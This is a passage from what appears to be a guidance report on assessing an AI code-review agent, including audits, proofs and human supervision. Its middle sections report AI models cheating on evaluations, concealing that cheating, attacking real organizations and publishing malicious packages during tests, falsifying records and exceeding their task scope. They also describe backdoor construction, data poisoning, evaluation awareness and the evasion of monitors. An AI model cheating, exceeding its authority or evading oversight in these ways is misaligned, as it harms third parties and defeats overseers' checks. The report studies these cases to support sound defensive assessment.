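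### Outputs that someone can check

An analyst can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, so false alarms are much easier to correct than misses. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of AI agents built around this difference. The agents list suspicious places in the code, judge which are likely to be real flaws and try to make the program crash there. If they fail, the system drops the alarm. Its designers preferred to let doubtful cases through the earlier stages, because the system could hardly recover a flaw it had missed.

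The system found 36 of 40 flaws from AIxCC, a competition for automated flaw-finding tools. It ran out of time on the other four after using a lot of computing power. If the review agent runs out of time on a component, it should mark that component "not reviewed".

A crash alone doesn't prove that an agent found the flaw it described, because the program may have crashed for another reason. So Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on three versions of the code: before the faulty change, after it, and with the repair added. For most cases, they required the attack to work on the second version and fail on the other two. The reviewers still had to judge 48 of the 265 cases themselves, including some where the fault depended on the exact timing of events.

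Reproducing an attack can also reveal flaws missing from the testers' list of known ones. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested agents on real mobile apps and used small programs to check whether each attack worked. The apps contained 23 previously unreported flaws, none planted by the researchers, and the apps' maintainers have confirmed 12 of them. Testers who score every unexpected finding as a false alarm could therefore penalize an agent for correct findings.

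Nobody can reproduce the absence of a flaw the way they can reproduce a flaw. The owner can require the review agent to record which files it read and which attacks it tried, so an analyst can spot a component the agent barely examined. But this record would not expose most misses like those in Yang and colleagues' study, where the agent usually looked in the right file but misunderstood the problem.

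When a report finds no flaws in a program, a formal proof can sometimes make that finding checkable. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every possible input, written precisely enough for another program, called a proof checker, to verify each step. For example, a proof might show that a component never writes outside its own area of memory, which would rule out a class of flaws, including rare ones that no practical number of tests would trigger.

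Writing such proofs is a promising use of AI because the assessor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them. A language model can try thousands of times, and the checker will reject every attempt with a faulty step. Models can already write proofs that checkers accept, most visibly in mathematics. People have usually agreed on the statement to prove in mathematics, but somebody has to decide what "secure" means for each piece of software.

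If that statement is wrong or incomplete, the proof can be valid and the component still unsafe. For example, a component proven never to write outside its memory might still let any user read the payroll. A model that writes both the statement and the proof might also prove something weaker than the owner wanted, such as that the component is safe for inputs shorter than 100 characters. An expert therefore needs to read the statement closely, even if nobody reads the proof.

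A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the computer. In the experiment by Knight and Leveson, four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles where the specification required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds its numbers, so these programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would not have revealed these errors.

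Most of the 20,000 components on the network probably have no proof, and writing one for a large existing program is a major project. The owner could reserve proofs for small components that handle data from outside, where a single flaw would do the most damage.

### Learning from flaws that surface later

Some misses become known later, when an attacker uses the flaw, an outside researcher publishes it or a supplier issues a repair. The office can then look up what the agent reported about that component, but only if it has kept the clean reports and recorded the versions of the agent and the component. Researchers who evaluate breast screening use similar evidence when they count cancers that appear between scheduled screenings.

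The office can also estimate the catch rate from published flaws. If outsiders publish 20 flaws in components that the agent has already reviewed, and the agent had reported 17 of them, the estimated catch rate is 85%. Nobody planted these flaws, so the office doesn't have to worry about whether they are realistic. But with only 20 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The office should count only flaws published after the agent's review and after its model was trained, since the agent might otherwise have already learned about them.

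The main weakness is delay. Yang and colleagues built their collection from flaws that developers had unknowingly accepted into their software and that someone later reported, and they note that such flaws can persist for years. Suppose the review agent misses ten new flaws a year, and each has a 20% chance of being discovered in each following year. At the end of the third year, the office would know of five or six of the 30 misses. If the agent had caught 270 flaws by then, the office would calculate a miss rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%.

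| Year of the miss | Flaws missed | Known by the end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 5.6 |

Waiting longer would help, but some flaws never enter the record. An attacker who uses a flaw successfully has a strong reason to keep it secret. Public records also have large gaps. *MobileCybench* used a reference list of 24 flaws in its apps, only one of which had been public before the researchers began. The list isn't a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all flaws goes unreported.

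The flaws that surface are also a biased sample. Outside researchers mostly examine popular software, so they are unlikely to find flaws in a component that only this network uses. If they search with AI models similar to the agent's, they will tend to find the flaws it has already caught and overlook the ones it missed. The agent's catch rate on published flaws would then be higher than its true catch rate, for the same reason that two similar agents produce too low an estimate of the flaws that remain.

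The right method therefore depends on the kind of error the office wants to find:

| Kind of error | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clean reports that are fairly common, at 1 in 100 or more | Random audit | Usually finds nothing when errors are rarer |
| Misses of flaws that testers can imitate | Seeded errors | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
| Misses that differ from one reviewer to another | Double review with capture-recapture | Shared blind spots make the estimate too low |
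| False alarms | Reproducing the reported flaw | Some real flaws are hard to reproduce |
| Breaches of a rule that somebody can state exactly | Formal proof | The rule may be wrong or leave something out |
| Misses of a kind that nobody expected | Later incidents and published flaws | Evidence arrives late, and some never arrives |

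## Judging ambiguous and hidden behaviour

Planted flaws and audits work when testers can tell what the agent did and whether it was right, but sometimes they can't tell. An agent may reach the right answer in a way the rules forbid, or attack a real computer while writing that the computer is simulated. Other behaviour may never appear in testing, because it depends on an input that nobody tries or because the model acts differently when it detects a test.

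### One model, three scores

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered the scoring problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

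GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

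| How the cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

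The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the task as intended. Counting it as success shows how often the model gets the result by any means, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The cautious rule therefore depends on the decision. An official deciding whether a tool is useful enough should count cheating as failure, and one assessing how dangerous a stolen copy would be should count it as success.

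The invented review agent could raise the same problem. It caught 180 of the 200 planted flaws in its test. Suppose the logs show that it found 30 of those 180 only after opening a file where the testers had listed the flaws.

| How the 30 cases count | Catch rate | Estimated real flaws missed, given 90 caught |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 150 of 200, or 75% | 30 |
| Not at all | 150 of 170, or 88% | 12 |
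| As catches | 180 of 200, or 90% | 10 |

The testers can move the list out of reach and rerun the frozen agent on the same 30 components, without having to decide what it meant by opening the file. If it catches 24 this time, its catch rate is 174 out of 200, or 87%. METR couldn't correct its own result as easily, because the cheating affected many tasks in different ways. As with disputed flaws, testers should set the rule before the test and report the counts.

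AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or doing something its rules prohibit, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label does not imply that the model intended to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

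AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, the model considered there whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. An assessor should therefore score the record of actions and treat the model's own account as weak evidence.

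### Why the models attacked real organizations

Motive becomes harder to ignore when an agent harms somebody. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organizations during tests. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

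The actions themselves are well documented. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. A third model, used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

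Anthropic first inferred that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers want). In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now describes two faults in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

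The new reading relies partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

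These experiments show what changes a model's behaviour, which is more useful to an official than a verdict on its motive. Clearer instructions would probably help with a model like Opus 4.7, but much less with one like Mythos 5. When the researchers restarted the third model, Anthropic's newest, it kept attacking in most of the runs. In July, Anthropic had taken some encouragement from that model stopping by itself, but a single stop is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, just as one caught flaw is weak evidence of a catch rate.

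The revised account also calls for caution. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and its evidence from inside Mythos 5 only weakly suggests that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation. The first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

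Without settling any of this, an official can conclude that telling a model it has no network connection is not a safeguard, and that an agent equipped to attack may act on anything it can reach. For example, the review agent runs code in a closed test area, which a wrongly set switch could connect to the live network. Staff should try to get out of the test area themselves before the agent starts work there.

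### What the Hugging Face investigators could infer

During a cyber test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

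Wijk and colleagues think that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and some agents had already concluded this, so a list of answers would have been little use to them. They were looking for a way to make a failed task pass. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

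The investigators had good evidence for this reading, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But the 700 agents that wrote down the same purpose were reading one another's messages, so their accounts were not independent. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained false records that the agents themselves had produced. All the falsification the investigators noticed was small in scale, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful cases.

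The practical lessons for an official hardly depend on whether the agents wanted answers or information. Logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them. If many copies of an agent run side by side, assessors should test whether the copies can communicate and, if they can, treat them as one system.

The impossible tasks also recur in other cases. A model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure from outside after a misconfiguration had made its task unsolvable. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. These cases are few, and nobody has compared them with a control group, but they are a good reason to give an agent an acceptable way to fail. The "not reviewed" result gives the review agent one. Testers should include some components that the agent cannot analyse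 and check whether it uses that result.

### GPT-6 Astra and the attack nobody requested

AISI designed a test around such incidents before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It ran Astra and other models in a simulation and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

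The figures reflect each model's skill as well as its willingness to break rules, because a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. Skill may not account for the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the other two. Astra behaved better than they did in one respect, because it often asked for permission first and they never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

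AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so a simple misunderstanding is less likely to be the full explanation. According to AISI, the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them.

OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment tests, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This finding and AISI's can both be right, because OpenAI summarizes many tests and AISI closely examined one kind of attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent results, although the system card, the developer's own report on the model, describes them. Socket sells software security, so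 it has an interest in the subject, but the objection is fair. An official should give most weight to the test closest to the proposed use, which is AISI's for an agent that handles software components.

A written scope is therefore not enough to constrain such a model. Under its statement of use, the review agent may never change or remove a component, and the network should enforce this by denying it write access to live systems. If the agent can request more authority, the default answer must be no until a person replies.

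AISI has had to judge a real incident on the same basis. The incident, which led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests, occurred while it was running seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's conclusion that "the behaviour was possible, sustained, and new". Outsiders can check whether the agent's conduct fits each of those words, and together they were enough to justify new controls even though it was still unclear what the agent had believed.

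### Planted triggers

All these cases came to light because the agents did something visible. A backdoor gives testers much less evidence. Someone plants a behaviour in a model, and it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A supplier could hide the trigger in the one flawed component that it wants the review agent to pass.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing cannot reliably find such behaviour. Their first construction uses a digital signature, the method by which a computer checks that a software update really comes from its maker. It works in three steps:

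1. The person planting the backdoor creates a secret key, which produces signatures, and a matching public key, which only checks them.
2. That person adds a check to the model. The check looks for a valid signature hidden in the input.
3. If there is none, the model gives its normal answer. If there is one, the model gives the answer that the planter wants.

A tester who can only feed inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so thirty million clean trials would be no better than three hundred at ruling out this backdoor. Cryptographers have not proved that forgery is impossible, but they assume that no realistic computer can do it, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

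The second result covers inspectors who can open the model and might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under a further cryptographic assumption, how to plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of network so that even a person with the whole model and its training data could not feasibly detect it. These networks are far simpler than today's language models. The proof doesn't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a large model, and clumsier backdoors may be quite easy to find. But if the assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that guarantees every model it passes is free of backdoors.

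An attacker can plant a trigger without controlling the developer, because models learn from public text and anyone can publish a web page. In October 2025, AISI described work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this kind of attack, called data poisoning, may be easier than people had believed. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in every model, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

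The study makes it hard to argue that a model is safe because its training data was too large to poison, but 250 documents is not an estimate of what it would take to corrupt a review agent. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than passing a flawed component while reviewing others normally. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

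### Models that recognize a test

A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone having planted that behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI gave an example in April 2026, when it ran an open-source agent in a closed environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. According to AISI, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

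Developers' own reports now treat a model's awareness of being evaluated as a limit on their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

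Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic reports that the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if the target had been real, or they might have convinced themselves that a real target was simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did. The simulation can't show which, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real use.

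Test results can be much weaker evidence when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose the review agent passes 299 trials without a miss, which would normally put its miss rate below 1%. If its reasoning shows that it recognized 250 of them as tests, only 49 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 6%. Even that may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing so.

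A drop in observed misconduct can therefore be hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring in one way, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This argument has some force, but it would be unreasonable to hold both good and bad conduct against a model. Evaluators need to find out why the misconduct fell, and METR says that the usual tests before release cannot show this. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

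### What to ask the supplier for

An official can't demand proof that nothing is hidden, but can ask for five kinds of evidence that each rule out some explanations.

| Evidence | What it can help exclude | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where the model and its data came from | A model that somebody altered after testing; data from sources the office distrusts | Poisoned text from a source that looks respectable |
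| Test cases that the developer has never seen | A high score that comes from remembered answers | A planted trigger; good conduct that appears only in tests |
| Trials that closely resemble real use | Failures that ordinary conditions on the network bring out | Failures that need a rare condition or a secret trigger |
| Access to the model's internals | Some known kinds of hidden behaviour; some false accounts by the model of its own reasons | A backdoor built to survive inspection; behaviour that nobody knows how to look for |
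| Records of training | Training tasks that plainly rewarded the bad conduct | Causes spread across many tasks; anything the developer did not record |

The easiest check on a model's origin is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the installed model's fingerprint matches the tested model's, the office knows the two are the same, but not whether the model was sound to begin with. Checking the training data is much harder. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents drawn at random from a collection of 100 million would have only a 2.5% chance of coming across even one of 250 poisoned documents, and might not recognize it.

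The office can create unseen test cases itself, because the team that plants flaws can keep new ones on the isolated network and never send them to the supplier. It can also check for triggers by using a conventional program to strip the comments from a component and rename its variables, then giving the agent both versions. If the agent passes the original but flags the altered copy, an analyst should investigate. These changes would not remove a trigger in the code's working logic, so two clean reports are only weak evidence that the component has no trigger.

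Trials that resemble real use have caught what shorter tests missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use afterwards. Anthropic later admitted that its release tests had given no warning of the conduct seen in the Mythos 5 incident. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has now added one and expects other gaps remain. The review agent's owner can run it on real components for some months without analysts acting on its reports. This would show how the agent handles the network's own software, but not what it does with a component that an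 attacker has prepared.

Suppliers will resist giving access to a model's internals, and the methods for reading them are immature. Access is still worth requesting, because the alternative is to rely on what the model writes. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors of written reasoning, mostly in tests where it had instructed them to. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. Those that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, though its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A supplier that refuses to give its customers access might accept a cleared assessor who reports only the findings. The official should then know who could edit the report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve what METR published. METR says that it changed no conclusion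 as a result, but that the arrangement should not be treated as formal oversight.

Training records can show whether a developer rewarded the conduct that worries the official. METR has called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It may also end without an answer. Anthropic searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. More alignment training still reduced the fault on a test Anthropic had kept separate, so a remedy may work even when nobody can explain the original failure.

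If a supplier provides none of this, the official can still limit what a hidden behaviour could do by barring the office from relying solely on the agent's clean reports for the components most exposed to attackers.

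## Choosing between human supervision and automation

Officials often respond to doubts about an AI tool by putting a person in charge of it. How much safety this adds depends on what the person examines. With the hypothetical review agent, analysts who check only its alarms cannot find the flaws it missed. They could find some of those flaws by examining every component themselves, but this would take about forty times as long.

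### What each arrangement misses

Suppose analysts working without the agent would catch 75 of the network's 100 flaws, compared with the agent's 90. Suppose also that they need half a day to examine a component, and that when they check alarms they wrongly dismiss one real alarm in ten. The office could divide the work in several ways:

| Arrangement | Flaws missed in a year | Analysts' time in a year |
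|---|---|---|
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 25 | 10,000 days |
| The agent reviews everything, and staff act on every alarm unchecked | 10 | None |
| The agent reviews everything, and analysts check its alarms | 19 | 244 days |
| Both review everything separately, either can flag a component, and their misses are independent | 2.5 | 10,000 days |
| The same, but analysts catch only 30% of what the agent misses | 7 | 10,000 days |

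Having analysts check the agent's alarms leaves 19 flaws undetected. The analysts wrongly dismiss nine of the 90 flaws the agent caught, and they never see the ten it missed because they receive only components the agent flagged. Better analysts would dismiss fewer of the 90, but even perfect analysts would not find those ten.

The check dismisses nine real flaws, but it also dismisses 398 false alarms that would otherwise lead staff to isolate or replace sound components. Leaving aside the analysts' time, the check is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does less harm than about 44 unnecessary replacements (398 ÷ 9). On a high-assurance network, a missed flaw could easily do more harm than that. The office could recover some of the missed flaws by having a second analyst re-examine all 407 dismissed alarms, which takes about 204 days. If the second analyst finds only half of the nine flaws,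 that is about 45 days per flaw found.

A separate review of everything takes far more labor, occupying about 45 full-time analysts. If the analysts' errors are independent of the agent's, they catch 7.5 of its ten misses, at about 1,300 analyst-days per flaw. If they catch only 30% of its misses, each flaw takes about 3,300 analyst-days. The second figure is probably closer to the truth because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch, a pattern also found among separately written programs and among AI models.

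Both figures also hold only if every real flag leads to a repair. Somebody has to settle cases where the agent and the analysts disagree. If that person dismisses one real flag in ten, the total rises from 2.5 misses to about 12, which is more than the agent misses alone.

The office could also review only the most suspicious of the components that the agent passes. In the earlier example, six of the ten flaws the agent missed were in the 1,000 components ranked most suspicious. Reviewing those components takes 500 days and finds roughly two to five flaws, or one per 110 to 280 days.

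A short formula covers all these cases. Let c be the share of the agent's misses that the supervisor catches, and s the share of its catches that the supervisor wrongly dismisses:

flaws missed = 10 × (1 − c) + 90 × s

If the agent catches 90 flaws out of 100, supervision leaves fewer flaws than the agent alone only if c, the share of missed flaws the analyst catches, is more than nine times s, the share of real alarms the analyst dismisses. An analyst who dismisses one real alarm in ten would have to catch more than 90% of the missed flaws for supervision to help. If a better agent caught 99 flaws out of 100, c would have to be more than 99 times s. Supervision is therefore unlikely to improve on a very accurate agent, because the analyst has few missed flaws to catch and many real alarms to dismiss by mistake.

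### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of work, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally considered small.

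The average conceals a large difference. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
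| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits both rows. In over 95% of the arrangements they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The review agent is better than the analysts, so this evidence suggests that letting analysts make the final decision on every component would probably cause more misses.

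Nearly all of those experiments predate current models. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. They again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

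People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways. Such a division could help with the review agent, which in the earlier example caught 78 of 80 coding errors but only 12 of 20 unsafe settings. Suppose analysts catch 59 of the coding errors and 16 of the unsafe settings. If the agent handles the code and the analysts handle the settings, six flaws remain. If checking a component's settings takes an hour, this division needs 2,500 days. That is a quarter of the time needed for a full separate review, and it may miss fewer flaws.

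When a person makes the final decision, the result can be much less accurate than the AI system's own answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, with half of the physicians given access to GPT-4. Physicians typically scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases and a model that is now old, and nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or rejected good suggestions.

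### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Sometimes they act on wrong advice, and sometimes they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The second kind of error would leave the review agent's misses uncorrected.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the first kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge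 makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that separated good advice from bad. The researchers gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

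Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, took the test three years later and had done much better in practice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished. This is sensible, but an assessor who overstates the review agent's test results could make well-trained analysts less careful.

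Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject about nine tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

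A small study of breast screening tested how people perform when a machine flags nothing, which neither experiment could show. According to Sánchez, ten radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their typical detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they saw that the AI had marked nothing. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be different in practice. If analysts were affected in the same way, they would find about four of the review agent's ten misses after reading its clean reports, compared with seven without reading them. In a separate review, the office should therefore hide the agent's answer until the analyst has recorded a verdict.

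Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. So many wrong suggestions would be unusual in real use, because users would soon abandon the product. In a different study, physicians did about equally badly whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. A second analyst who reads the first analyst's verdict could therefore be misled as well.

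Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In a recent trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Accurate tools may make automation bias harder to avoid. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The review agent's clean reports are right 19,502 times out of 19,512, so an analyst who accepts them without checking will almost never be wrong.

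### Two military accidents

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to faults in the automated equipment that tracks aircraft and identifies them as friend or enemy. Organizational habits also contributed. The crews had authority over the weapon, but they were used to leaving the equipment on its automatic settings, and established practice favoured accepting its output.

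The opposite happened in 1988, when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Telling operators to distrust the machine, as the Patriot losses alone might suggest, or to obey it, as the Vincennes alone might suggest, does not help them recognize which case they are facing. The operators in both accidents also had very little time to gather other evidence. An analyst who can spend half a day trying to reproduce a flaw is in a much better position, provided the office protects that time when alarms pile up.

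### Why people miss rare flaws

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Searchers who almost never find anything come to expect nothing and may stop looking sooner.

This makes the analysts' 75% catch rate suspect if it comes from a test in which half of the components were flawed, because only one component in 200 is flawed on the network. If their catch rate there fell to 50%, analysts working alone would miss 50 flaws a year. Separate reviews by the analysts and the agent would miss five, even if the two failed independently.

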